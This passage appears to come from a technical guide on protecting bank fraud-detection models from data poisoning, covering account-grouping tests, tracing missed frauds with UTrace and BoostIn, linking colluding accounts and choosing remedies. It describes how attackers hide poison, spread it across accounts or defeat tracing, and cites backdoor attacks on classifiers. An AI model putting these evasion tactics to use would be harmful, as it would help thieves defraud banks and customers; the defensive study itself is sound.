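False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. If a detector wrongly flags 500 of every 10,000 legitimate transfers, the increase adds between 67 and 414 false alarms. Paladini and colleagues had chosen settings that would at most double the number of false positives, so a bank that can't handle so many would have to accept a weaker defence.

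The defence reduced thefts by 18% to 84% against thieves with full knowledge, but the bank still never caught them. Deleting unusual transfers did not consistently help, because the thieves' transfers resembled the victims' own. In later simulations on Italian bank transfers, none of the six defences tested worked best against both poisoning attacks.

The defence mostly works by stopping a thief's first transfers. Once one gets through, the model is much less likely to catch the ones that follow. With the support vector machine, the defence greatly reduced total thefts, but in some cases the remaining thefts grew faster from week to week than they did without it. The method also assumes the training data was clean before the attack began, so a bank still needs to audit the data it already has.

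### Using simulated frauds to check one account

The bank can also use simulated frauds in that audit, because a trusted set may contain none like those a thief would commit in a particular customer's account. It can test whether a few suspicious payments have made the account easier to rob, and whether they did so by changing the model or the customer's history.

Suppose the bank creates 100 simulated frauds for the customer with 200 genuine payments. It trains one model with the 4 suspicious transfers and one without them. It also calculates the history features of the simulated frauds with and without those transfers. The table shows how many simulated frauds the models might catch.

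| | Suspicious transfers left out of the history | Suspicious transfers included in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without them | 80 | 55 |
| Model trained with them | 76 | 50 |

Here, the bank loses about 25 detections to the altered history and only 4 or 5 to the altered model. Deleting the transfers from the training data would do little for this customer unless the bank also removed them from the history features. If the larger difference were between the rows, the model would be the main problem, and other customers might be at risk too.

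The check requires only one extra training run per account, plus some scoring. To judge whether a difference of 4 or 5 could be due to chance, the bank should repeat the check with random groups of 4 genuine payments from similar accounts. The result depends on how well the simulated frauds match what a real thief would do. If the bank changes the network in every simulated fraud, the check does not cover a thief who works through the customer's own computer.

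### Dividing an account into smaller groups

To find suspicious payments, the bank can divide accounts into smaller groups and apply the group removal test to each. The Italian records include the session, IP address, network, payee and time of each transfer, and many banks also record the device.

| Grouping | What the bank needs | How an attacker can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Account and session | A session number stored with each payment | Make only one transfer per session, or use the customer's own session |
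| Account and device or network | Reliable records of the customer's usual devices and connections | Work through the customer's device, or imitate its details |
| Account and period | Enough payments in each period | Spread a few transfers over many months |
| Payee, across all customers | The payee's account number | Use a new payee account for each theft |

Grouping payments by session gives the smallest groups, but they are usually too small to test. The thief in the Italian simulations avoided making several transfers within a short time, because that looks suspicious. Most poisoned sessions would therefore contain only one poisoned transfer, and removing a single transfer rarely changes a model measurably. Session numbers are more useful after the test, because investigators who confirm one fraud can then check everything else that happened in the same session.

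Grouping payments by device or network produces larger groups. To stop a thief from splitting these groups up with fake devices, the bank can limit each account to two groups: payments from devices the customer had already used by a certain date, and payments from all other devices. Honest customers also buy new phones and travel, so the second group will often be innocent, and the bank should compare it with the same kind of group in other accounts.

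This grouping works against *information stealing*, in which the thief obtains the customer's login details and connects from another device. It fails against *transaction hijacking*, in which malware on the customer's computer redirects a genuine transfer to the thief. The redirected transfer still has the customer's usual IP address, network and session. But it leaves a bill unpaid, so the customer is more likely to hear about it from the intended recipient.

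A thief may also be able to imitate the customer's connection without hijacking anything. In Ventura's simulations for *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, the attacker could choose the IP address, network, payee and text message confirmation to match the victim's habits. Such imitation would also weaken the defence based on simulated frauds, which relies on a thief's transfers differing from the customer's in those details. Paladini and colleagues didn't test that defence against such an attacker.

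Grouping by period works when a thief is active for a short time. Suppose a customer makes 40 payments a month for four years, and a thief adds 10 transfers in one month. The ratio *p* / √*n* is 0.2 for the whole account but 1.4 for that month. If the thief instead makes one transfer a month for ten months, the ratio for each month is below 0.2, and dividing the account does not help. The bank also has to choose its periods carefully, because a takeover that runs from one period into the next splits the poison between two groups.

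All of these groupings need accounts with many payments. The Italian customers made about eight transfers each in four months. If a thief adds four, the poison makes up a third of the account, so it isn't heavily diluted, but dividing twelve payments by device or month leaves groups too small to test. For customers like these, the bank has to combine payments from several accounts.

### Grouping by payee across victims

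If a thief transfers money from 30 accounts into a single account, grouping transfers by payee collects the thefts from every victim and leaves out the victims' honest payments. In the Italian simulations, this would have produced a group of 55 to 114 poisoned transfers, enough for a ratio between 7 and 11. Removing the group from both the training and the evaluation data also stops the poison in one victim's account from protecting the poison in another's.

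The simulations give no evidence that a test by payee would work. Paladini and colleagues assigned the thief's payees at random, so the test would have found almost nothing in their data. A real thief can spread transfers across payees in this way only by obtaining many accounts. At the prices Group-IB found, a separate account for each of 114 transfers would cost about $16,000 to $80,000. A thief who steals €388,342 can afford that. In the least profitable case, the thief stole €41,995 with about 88 accepted transfers, and separate accounts would cost $12,000 to $62,000, which may be more than the thief stole.

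Many thieves would therefore reuse accounts. With ten transfers to each payee, the ratio is still about 3, which is high enough to justify a closer look but not to prove guilt when the bank tests thousands of payees.

The groups also include landlords, electricity companies and other payees that many customers pay for legitimate reasons. Removing a large honest payee can damage the model, as with the shop that sells gift cards. The bank can reduce this problem by testing only each customer's first payment to a payee. An electricity company's first payments are spread over years, whereas a thief's new account may receive 30 within weeks. A new business can show the same pattern, so investigators should contact some of the senders before the bank draws a conclusion.

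When a thief uses stolen cards, the payee is usually an honest shop, so the bank would have to group purchases by something other than the payee. It would need a detail the thief has to reuse, such as a delivery address, if the shop shares it.

### Choosing which accounts to divide

Smaller groups require more computation. If a bank divides each of 100,000 accounts into four groups and each group needs one 2-minute training run, testing every group takes about 556 days on one machine. Testing only the 1,000 most vulnerable accounts takes less than six days.

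Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023), in *FRAUDability*, developed a way to estimate which accounts are most vulnerable. They used records from an online shopping platform with more than 500,000 users and 3 million transactions. For a sample of users, they inserted simulated frauds into the purchase history and calculated how much money a thief could take before a fraud detector flagged the activity. They then trained a second model to predict this amount from a user's past behaviour, so the platform wouldn't have to run the simulation for every user. The model's average error was low even when it was trained on only one week of transactions.

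The scores matter because attackers could calculate them too. In the experiments, attackers who picked accounts with high scores stole 30% to 166% more than those who picked at random, depending on how they designed the frauds. A bank could use the same scores to decide which accounts to divide first. It could also recalculate them after each retraining and investigate any account that had become much easier to steal from.

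The experiments measured evasion, so they don't show that poison collects in these accounts. A thief who wants to poison the model might prefer accounts with long histories for cover, whatever their scores, so the bank should add a random selection of accounts to the list. It can also score only the most suspicious payments in each account, which avoids some of the dilution without dividing accounts.

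### Testing the audit with planted poison

Because a stolen account can pass the test for many reasons, the bank needs to know how often its audit would miss one. To measure this, it can plant poisoned payments in a copy of its training data, as described earlier, but inside real customers' accounts. It might add 4 transfers to each of 30 accounts, retrain the model and see which groupings reveal them.

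The planted payments have to be realistic. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in tests of evasion. They first altered loan records freely and then discarded attacks that broke basic rules, such as a monthly instalment that didn't match the loan. This left an average of only 3.7 successful attacks. When they applied the main rule during the attack and let the attacker change only suitable fields, the average was 2,832.3. A bank that ignores such rules when generating poison, and then throws away the impossible examples, could wrongly conclude that its model is safe. *FraudBench* uses fixed data sets and doesn't feed accepted frauds back into training, so it can't replace a test that includes retraining.

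The bank should also plant poison from more than one kind of attack, because an audit that finds a few large thefts may still miss many small ones. In *AdvBench*, Biarese tested several attacks on five detectors that the simulated bank retrained every two weeks. Some attacks used only the decisions of the thief's own model, while others used its gradients to work out how to alter a transfer. Unless the thief had full knowledge of the bank's system, the gradient-based attacks stole far less money, but their transfers were more likely to get past the bank's model.

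## Finding accounts that work together and tracing errors to them

An attacker with several accounts can defeat the group removal test even without honest payments to hide among. If two accounts supply the same poison, removing either one leaves the other's payments in the training data, and the model keeps making the same errors.

### Why removing one account at a time fails

Suppose honest customers have reported 10 gift card frauds of one kind. Accounts A and B belong to the same attacker, and each adds 15 payments of this kind falsely labeled "legitimate". A simple model estimates the risk of a new payment of this kind as the share of past ones labeled "fraud", and flags it if the share is above half.

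| Training data | Fraud labels | "Legitimate" labels | Estimated risk | Decision | Log loss on a trusted fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 30 | 25% | Accept | 1.39 |
| Without A | 10 | 15 | 40% | Accept | 0.92 |
| Without B | 10 | 15 | 40% | Accept | 0.92 |
| Without both | 10 | 0 | 100% | Flag | 0 |

Removing only one of the two accounts leaves 15 false labels against 10 correct ones, so the model still accepts the fraud and recall stays the same. Removing both restores the right answer.

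Log loss does improve when the bank removes A, so a bank that uses it might notice a problem. The attacker can weaken this signal by using more accounts. If ten accounts add three false labels each, removing one account raises the estimated risk only from 25% to 27% and lowers the log loss only from 1.39 to 1.31.

When the first removal has a visible effect, the bank can delete that account and test the others again. With A gone, removing B raises the estimate from 40% to 100%. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of repeated testing for single examples. Repeated testing found influential sets that a fixed ranking missed, but it took more computation. The paper also showed that removing the two examples with the largest individual effects can change a model less than removing just one of them, because the effects partly cancel out. A bank therefore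 can't find colluding accounts just by taking the top-ranked accounts on its list.

Removing the first poisoned account sometimes has no effect. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) prove this in *UTrace* for an idealised case in which one model can fit both the clean and the poisoned data perfectly. The best model is then the same for any mixture of the two, so removing one of two identical poisoned accounts leaves the model and its log loss unchanged. This can happen with a backdoor, because the trigger never appears in honest payments, so no honest label contradicts the poison. Real training only approximates the idealised case, but the proof means that more accurate retraining won't solve the problem.

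Influence scores can underestimate colluding accounts, just as they can underestimate one account that dominates a small shop's sales. For linear regression, Hu and colleagues calculated how much more the model's prediction changes when someone removes all *c* copies of an example instead of one:

*c*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ch*)

Here *h* is the example's *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that is high for unusual examples. With two copies and a leverage of 0.01, removing both has 2.02 times the effect of removing one, so adding their separate effects gives a good estimate. With a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect. Colluding accounts are therefore hardest to judge separately when they poison a rare kind of payment.

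The example with A and B shows the same error. For a logistic regression with one parameter for this kind of payment, influence functions predict that removing both accounts will lower the log loss by 0.75, but it actually falls by 1.39. The correction by Heo and colleagues reduces the predicted fall to 0.66 because it allows for later removals helping less than earlier ones, whereas here the second removal helps more than the first.

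The bank can't test every pair either. With 100,000 accounts, that would take one machine about 19,000 years at 2 minutes per pair, so the bank needs a way to narrow down the candidates.

### Starting from a missed fraud

One way to find accounts that work together is to wait for the model to make an error and trace it back to the training data. Suppose a cardholder disputes a €400 gift card purchase that the model scored as safe. The bank can look for the training payments that contributed most to that low score and the accounts they came from.

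This method avoids a weakness of the group removal test, which needs trusted examples of the kind of fraud the attacker is planning, because a successful attack supplies such an example. The drawback is that it can't be used until somebody has lost money.

Tracing can also help when defences during training have failed. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that those defences often had limited effect when many participants were malicious or when participants' data differed widely. A bank's customers also differ widely. The paper's method, FLForensics, traces a misclassified input back to the participants responsible.

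Most missed frauds probably have nothing to do with poisoning. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) points out that an inaccurate model or an evasion attack can cause the same kind of error. Tracing an error will always rank some accounts highest, so the bank needs to compare their scores with the scores accounts get when ordinary errors are traced.

Shan and colleagues' method looks for a set of training examples that together caused the error:

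1. Start with all the training data as suspects. For each example, calculate how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot it.
2. Sort the suspects into two clusters, so that examples with similar effects are together.
3. Make the model forget one cluster, by training it to give every class the same probability for those examples while keeping its answers for the rest.
4. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, clear the cluster. Otherwise, keep it under suspicion.
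5. Divide the remaining suspects again, and stop when no more clusters can be cleared.

In tests on images and malware, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The malware test took about an hour with 600,000 training examples. In one image test, ordinary influence functions scored below 69% on both measures.

The method doesn't use account information until the end, so spreading similar poison over several accounts doesn't necessarily split it into several clusters. The bank could find the poisoned payments first and then look up who made them. However, in the image attacks that changed labels, poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data by default, far more than the few payments per victim in the Italian bank simulations.

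According to Rose and colleagues, Camel instead makes the model forget each user's data in turn and checks whether this corrects the error. It is designed for organisations that train a joint model without showing one another their data. In *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues note that this kind of training protects privacy but reduces robustness. If ten banks trained a shared fraud model this way, Camel would test one bank at a time.

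### Why forgetting is different from retraining

The forgetting step in both methods approximates retraining without account A. Retraining removes the account's payments, whereas forgetting keeps them and trains the model to make uncertain predictions about them, which makes forgetting less vulnerable to masking.

Suppose accounts A and B each supply 15 of the 30 payments of one kind, so no honest labels contradict them. A model retrained without A still estimates 0% risk, because B's 15 payments remain. Forgetting A instead changes the target for its payments to 50%, which raises the estimate for all such payments to about 25%. This makes the model less confident in the wrong answer and brings A under suspicion.

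An attacker can exploit the approximation. Rose and colleagues did this by adding many random labels to the poison, so the model was already unsure about the attacker's inputs and forgetting the poison changed little. In an image test, the forgetting method caught a single malicious data owner only 22% of the time, and it caught none when there were four. UTrace caught at least 95% in both cases.

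That attack would work less well on a fraud model, which has only two classes. Its most uncertain score would be a 50% chance of fraud, and most banks would flag a payment with that score. But when fraud is rare, training the model towards 50% to make it forget an honest customer's gift card purchases also raises the scores of other gift card purchases. The honest customer then looks responsible for the missed fraud.

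If the bank instead used the normal fraud rate, say 0.2%, as the neutral answer, forgetting a poisoned account would barely raise the low scores that the poison had produced. Neither choice works well for finding hidden fraud, so before relying on either, a bank should check on its own data whether forgetting gives similar results to retraining.

### How UTrace scores an account

UTrace doesn't remove anything. It compares the direction in which each training example pushed the model with the direction that would make the model more confident in its error. For a bank, the steps would be:

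1. During training, save the model at several checkpoints. At each one, record the gradient of every payment's loss.
2. When a fraud slips through, label it "legitimate", as the model did, and calculate its gradient at the same checkpoints.
3. For each training payment, calculate the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they point in opposite directions.
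4. Add up the cosines over the checkpoints, giving more weight to those where the model was learning faster.
5. For each account, average the *k* highest scores.
6. Rank the accounts, and flag those above a threshold based on ordinary errors.

In symbols, the score of training payment *z* for missed fraud *ẑ* is

*I*(*z*, *ẑ*) = Σ *η<sub>t</sub>* cos(*g<sub>t</sub>*(*z*), *g<sub>t</sub>*(*ẑ*))

where *η<sub>t</sub>* is the learning rate at checkpoint *t* and *g<sub>t</sub>* is the gradient.

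Masking doesn't directly affect this score. For a given set of checkpoints, a payment gets the same score whether the training data contains one copy of it or fifty, so B's payments don't lower A's score.

Averaging only the *k* highest scores keeps honest payments from diluting the scores of poisoned ones. Suppose an account has 2,000 payments, of which 4 are poisoned and score 0.9, while the others average 0. The average over the whole account is 0.0018, which is too small to stand out. With *k* = 4, the average is 0.9. This method could help find the partly controlled accounts that the group removal test misses.

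The best value of *k* depends on the attack. In one backdoor test with four malicious owners, UTrace identified nearly all of them with *k* = 32 but less than 40% with *k* = 64. For another attack, the best value was 256. Values below 16 also weakened the results on these images.

A bank would need a much smaller *k*, since an account with 40 payments has hardly any left to exclude when *k* is 32. It should also compare accounts with similar numbers of payments, because an honest customer with 2,000 payments is more likely than one with 40 to have made a few that happen to resemble the missed fraud.

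The gradients are small enough to store. Rose and colleagues compressed each one to 64 numbers in their main image tests and used 50 checkpoints. With the same settings and 4 bytes per number, the gradients for 5 million payments would take up 64 gigabytes.

The score is less informative for simple fraud models. In logistic regression, a payment's gradient is (*p* − *y*)*x*, where *p* is the estimated risk, *y* is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate, and *x* is the list of features. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so for two payments labeled "legitimate" it measures only how similar their features are. An honest customer who buys the same gift cards as the fraudster gets the same score. A two-class neural network has a similar problem if the bank uses only the gradients of its last layer, although the cosine then compares features the network has learned. UTrace can narrow down the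 accounts, but the bank still has to find out which customers were honest.

### Tests with several malicious owners

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on two image collections, a set of film reviews and a malware data set, using ten attacks. They divided each data set among 10 data owners, of whom 1 to 4 were malicious, and spread the same total amount of poison among the malicious ones. They chose thresholds meant to flag 0.1% of honest owners after ordinary errors.

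The table shows the percentage of malicious owners caught in tests on CIFAR-10 images. The subpopulation attack used false labels to make the model misclassify a small group of similar images, much as a fraudster might target purchases from one shop. The other two attacks altered images slightly and left their labels correct.

| Malicious owners | Subpopulation: forgetting | Subpopulation: UTrace | Witches' Brew: forgetting | Witches' Brew: UTrace | Sleeper Agent: forgetting | Sleeper Agent: UTrace |
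|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1 | 72.2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 79.4 | 35.3 |
| 2 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 47.2 | 26.1 |
| 3 | 19.8 | 47.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 23.1 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0.2 |

Forgetting was better at catching a single owner who carried out the subpopulation attack, but UTrace was better when two or more owners worked together. Both methods did poorly against the clean-label attacks once several owners took part. This is a concern for the gift card case because the fraudster's purchases are also correctly labeled.

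The rankings were much better than these figures suggest. In the Witches' Brew test, the owner with the highest UTrace score was always malicious, even with four malicious owners, when the threshold caught none of them. The threshold may have missed them partly because the researchers standardised the scores. If they did this across owners, a single high score among ten would be 3 standard deviations above the average, but four equally high scores would be only 1.2 above it. Four accounts among 100,000 would hardly affect the average, so a bank might not have this problem. It should still start with the highest-ranked accounts, even if none exceeds the threshold.

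UTrace also outperformed forgetting in some tests on other data. When four owners planted a backdoor in malware data by altering features that mattered to the model, UTrace caught 98% of them and forgetting caught 6%. When the backdoor used random features instead, UTrace caught only 2% and forgetting caught none. For film reviews with a fixed sentence as the trigger, UTrace caught 81% and forgetting caught none.

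Doubling the number of owners to 20 had mixed effects. With eight malicious owners, UTrace caught 60% of those behind the subpopulation attack. It caught 43% of those behind a simple image backdoor, down from 95% when four of ten owners were malicious. Forgetting caught all of the backdoor attackers but none of the subpopulation attackers.

The data owners in these experiments are more like a group of banks than a bank's customers. Each CIFAR-10 owner supplied about 5,000 images, and at least a tenth of the owners were malicious. If a bank traces one missed fraud through 100,000 accounts, a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 100 innocent customers. If four accounts are colluding and the method catches 24% of them, only about one in a hundred flagged accounts is guilty.

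Tracing several similar frauds would help rule out chance matches, but honest customers who regularly buy the same gift cards would still score highly each time.

### Tracing errors through boosted trees

Like influence functions, UTrace doesn't work directly on decision trees, so a bank that uses boosted trees such as XGBoost needs another method. Several methods can estimate how training examples influence these models, although *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) describes research on how they handle wrong labels as relatively sparse.

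Each tree sends a payment through a series of questions to one of its *leaves*, and each leaf adds a value to the payment's score or subtracts one. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, developed a method called BoostIn that uses these leaves. If a training payment and the missed fraud reach the same leaf, BoostIn estimates how much the training payment changed the leaf's value and how much that changed the loss on the fraud. If they reach different leaves, the training payment gets no score from that tree. The total is

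Σ *L′<sub>t</sub>* · *η* · (*g<sub>t</sub>* + *h<sub>t</sub>θ<sub>t</sub>*) / (*H<sub>t</sub>* + *λ*)

summed over the trees in which both payments reach the same leaf. Here *L′<sub>t</sub>* is the slope of the missed fraud's loss, *g<sub>t</sub>* and *h<sub>t</sub>* are the slope and curvature of the training payment's loss, and *θ<sub>t</sub>* is the leaf's value. *H<sub>t</sub>* is the total curvature for all training payments in the leaf, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is a constant that limits extreme values. If the bank labels the missed fraud "legitimate", a positive total means that the training payment helped the model to accept it.

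Dividing by *H<sub>t</sub>* makes one payment matter more in a leaf with 40 payments than in one with 40,000. Copies in a colluding account reduce a payment's score but don't hide it completely, since every copy in the leaf gets a share.

Brophy and colleagues tested eight methods on 22 tables of real data, with four widely used kinds of boosted trees. In one test, they ranked the training examples by influence on a single prediction, deleted the top 0.1% to 2%, retrained the model and measured how much the prediction got worse. BoostIn was among the best methods in most tests. It was about 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence, the method from *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018).

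BoostIn did less well when the researchers relabeled influential examples instead of deleting them. Methods that select training examples reaching many of the same leaves as the test example did better. A bank that suspects false labels could therefore run both kinds of method and compare the results.

Exact retraining with one example removed at a time identified the most influential single example, as expected, but was surprisingly bad at finding influential sets, doing little better than chance. On average, removing the two examples it ranked highest had less effect than removing only the first.

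This happens because removing even one example can change a tree's splits, which affects predictions for many unrelated payments. BoostIn avoids this noise by keeping the splits fixed. Recalculating the scores after each removal improved every method except random selection, but exact retraining still fell behind BoostIn as more examples were removed. A bank that uses boosted trees may therefore learn little about how a small account acts in combination with others by retraining once without it.

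Because of its shortcut, BoostIn leaves out the effect of any changes the poison makes to a tree's splits, such as moving a threshold from €300 to €500. It can therefore miss most of the effect of poison that works mainly this way.

A bank could combine the two approaches by calculating BoostIn scores for all payments and averaging the *k* highest in each account, as UTrace does. With 5 million payments and 500 trees, this takes about 2.5 billion leaf comparisons per missed fraud, which one machine can handle. Neither Rose and colleagues nor Brophy and colleagues tested this combination, so the bank should first try it on poison it has planted in several accounts.

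### Linking accounts before testing them

Once tracing has produced a list of suspicious accounts, the bank can look for connections between them. Suppose 300 accounts score highly for a missed gift card fraud. Testing every pair would take 44,850 training runs, or about 62 days on one machine. If the bank's records link some of the accounts into 40 groups, testing all 40 groups would take 80 minutes in total.

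The bank can represent the accounts as a graph, in which each account is a point and a line joins two accounts that have something in common:

| Link | Why colluding accounts may share it | Honest accounts it also links | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | One person operates several accounts | Families who share a tablet | Use a separate phone for each account, or fake the device details |
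| Payee | The accounts send money to the same place | Tenants of one landlord | Use several payee accounts |
| Postal address | Cards or goods go to one place | Households and student residences | Use different delivery addresses |
| Network | The attacker works from one connection | Colleagues, and customers of one mobile operator | Rent separate connections |
| Timing | One person or program makes all the payments | Customers who shop at busy times | Spread the payments out |

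These links can be weak evidence that accounts are working together. The Indian bank data contained over 26,000 more accounts than addresses, so at least that many accounts shared an address with another. Most presumably belonged to families or neighbours. Shared networks are even weaker evidence, because 500 employees who bank from the same office connection produce 124,750 linked pairs.

Coincidences in timing are also common. Suppose each of the 300 accounts buys from the shop in 8 randomly chosen hours out of the 300 it is open that month. Any two accounts have about a 0.07% chance of buying in the same hour three or more times, but with 44,850 pairs, about 30 pairs will do this by chance. Real customers prefer certain hours, so the true number would be higher.

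The bank can reduce these errors by giving more weight to rare connections. A phone used by two accounts is more informative than a network used by 5,000. The bank could ignore any device, payee, address or network shared by more than, say, 20 accounts, and require two different kinds of link before it puts accounts in the same group. These rules wouldn't group the 500 colleagues, but they would still group a family that shares a tablet and an address.

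The bank also has to prevent groups from growing through long chains of links. If A shares a phone with B, B shares an address with C, and C shares a network with hundreds of colleagues, following every link would put them all in one group. Removing that group would delete so many honest payments that it could hide the effect of the poison. The bank can avoid this by requiring each account to be linked to most of the others in its group.

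A link between accounts only justifies applying the group removal test to them together. The bank should set the test's threshold by removing other linked groups of the same size, such as ordinary households, because families, unlike unrelated customers, tend to shop in similar places.

Clustering worked on a large scale in Ramachandran and colleagues' webmail study, but stolen accounts that vote for spam in large numbers are probably easier to link than bank accounts that each make a few ordinary purchases.

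A careful attacker can also avoid most links. At the prices Group-IB found, 50 separate phones would cost $3,750 to $5,000, on top of the cost of the accounts. The attacker can't separate the accounts' effects on the model as easily, because the poison works only if their payments push the model towards the same error. The bank can therefore use tracing scores to group accounts that have no recorded link. For example, it can remove the 10 highest-ranked accounts together, then the top 20, and so on. Some of those accounts will belong to honest gift card buyers. If removing a group reduces the error, the bank can put accounts back one at a time to see which bring it back, although colluding accounts may do so only when several return together.

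## Deciding what to remove and checking the retrained model

The tests described so far may flag mostly honest accounts. Suppose 50 of a bank's 100,000 accounts contain poison. A test that finds all 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 1,050 accounts, fewer than 5% of which contain poison. If the bank deleted all the flagged accounts from its training data, it would lose the payment records of about 1,000 honest customers.

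### Shortening the list

The bank can rank the accounts by how much the model improves without each one and act only on those at the top. Suppose half of the poisoned accounts rank above 99.9% of the honest ones. If the bank raises its threshold to that level, it flags 25 poisoned accounts and about 100 honest ones. A fifth of the flags are now correct, but the other 25 poisoned accounts stay in the training data.

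Testing the 1,050 accounts a second time can clear most of the honest ones. If the second test finds 45 of the 50 poisoned accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, 55 accounts remain flagged, and 82% of them are poisoned. With one 2-minute training run per account, the second test takes one machine 35 hours.

The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the bank uses the same trusted set twice, many honest customers will fail both tests, so it should use a second trusted set with frauds from different months.

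The bank still has to decide where to set the second threshold. One common approach limits the *false discovery rate*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of flags that are wrong. The calculation uses *p-values*. An account's p-value is the probability that removing an honest account would improve the model at least as much. The bank can estimate it from the 1,000 random comparison accounts that it removed to calibrate the test. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, as Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, set it out, then has three steps:

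1. Sort the *N* accounts by p-value, smallest first.
2. Compare the p-value in position *i* with the limit *i* × *q*/*N*, where *q* is the false discovery rate the bank will accept.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is within its limit, and flag every account up to that position.

With *q* = 10% and 1,050 accounts, the limit for the 50th account is 50 × 0.1/1,050, or about 0.0048. About 5 of the 1,000 honest accounts will have p-values that low by chance. If 45 poisoned accounts also have p-values that low, the procedure flags about 50 accounts.

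| Method | Accounts flagged | Poisoned accounts among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, 1% threshold | about 1,050 | 50 | 5% |
| First test, 0.1% threshold | about 125 | 25 | 20% |
| Second test, 1% threshold | about 55 | 45 | 82% |
| Second test, if 30% of the honest accounts fail both | about 345 | 45 | 13% |
| Second test with Benjamini-Hochberg, *q* = 10% | about 50 | 45 | 90% |

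If the bank applied the procedure directly to all 100,000 accounts, the limit for the 50th account would be 0.00005. Measuring such a small p-value takes about 20,000 comparison accounts, so narrowing the list first takes less work.

The 10% is an average over many audits. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that the share of wrong flags in any one audit can be higher, and that the guarantee fails if someone chooses the threshold after looking at the results. The bank should therefore fix *q* in advance.

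The guarantee also depends on how the bank obtains its p-values. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that many independent items can share one clean comparison set without invalidating the procedure. A bank's accounts meet these conditions only roughly, because the effect of removing one account depends on the others in the training data, and a few comparison accounts may be poisoned. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) handles contamination by having people check the comparison items with the highest scores. For a bank, this would mean investigating the few comparison accounts whose removal improved the model most.

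Attackers can also raise the false discovery rate. Chen and colleagues showed that changing a single test result can sometimes raise it considerably, especially when the procedure flags few items. An investigator should therefore look at each flagged account before the bank acts. At 20 minutes per account, reviewing 50 accounts takes about 17 hours, compared with 350 hours for the original 1,050.

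### Choosing a remedy

| Action | Fraud examples lost | Delay | Staff time | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the account's data | All those in the account | None | Low | Accounts opened for poisoning, even if their labels are correct |
| Delete part of the data | Few | Days | High | Stolen accounts |
| Correct the labels after investigation | None | Days | High | Hidden fraud and false disputes |
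| Reduce the account's weight in training | Part of their effect | None | Low | Accounts that remain doubtful |
| Cap every account's weight | Part of their effect, in busy accounts | None | Low | Poison concentrated in a few very active accounts |
| Hold new data back until labels mature | None, but recent ones arrive late | Weeks | Low | Fraud that cardholders report late |

Correcting labels is the most useful remedy where possible, because it turns a hidden fraud into an example the model can learn from. It can't help with the gift card fraudster, whose purchases are already labeled correctly, so the bank has to delete those purchases or reduce their weight.

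A reduced weight has to be low enough to change the model's decisions. In the earlier example, honest customers had reported 10 gift card frauds, and two colluding accounts had added 30 false "legitimate" labels. If the bank counts each false label as half a payment, the estimated risk rises from 25% to 40%, and the model still accepts the fraud. If it counts each as a fifth of a payment, the estimate rises to 62.5% and the model flags it.

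Like the source-based learning described earlier, a cap on every account's weight limits the influence of busy accounts without requiring the bank to identify anyone. It does not protect against four fraudulent transfers in a stolen account, or against poison spread thinly over many accounts.

If the bank holds data back, it can reduce the delay by using confirmed frauds immediately and holding back only payments labeled "legitimate" by default. The newest examples would then all be frauds, so the bank must make sure the model doesn't learn to treat anything recent, such as a newly opened shop, as suspicious.

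Whichever remedy it chooses, the bank has to apply it every time it retrains the model. Otherwise, the next day's training run will include the deleted payments again.

### Deleting too little or too much

A strict removal threshold protects honest customers but may leave enough poison for the attack to continue. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that most methods, including retraining from scratch without the known poison, performed poorly when the defender had identified 80% or less of the poisoned data. This happened even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) concludes that a retrained model is not a reliable benchmark for a clean model in such cases, because unidentified poison may remain.

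The 80% figure comes from particular attacks, so a bank shouldn't use it as a target. But it is a reason to be wary of the 0.1% threshold in the example above, which finds only half of the poisoned accounts.

Deleting too much data can make a model worse. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict which apps Google will remove from its store. The training data contained ordinary label errors, not a known attack. The paper measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen removed app above one that stayed in the store. None of the deletions it tested improved AUC. Deleting the 7,598 apps, out of 870,514, that all three error detectors had flagged lowered AUC by only 0.0003. Deleting every app that one of the detectors had flagged lowered it by 0.0232, because this also removed useful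 information.

The test data contained the same kinds of error as the training data, so the study could not show the full benefit of cleaning. Default labels cause the same problem for a bank.

### Honest customers with unusual habits

Some customers' payments are wrongly flagged more often than others'. Someone who works nights, sends money to relatives abroad or buys gift cards for a company's staff may have few similar customers in the training data. Their payments can look like an attack, and if the bank deletes those records, the model loses its best examples of how such customers behave. It may then block more of their genuine payments.

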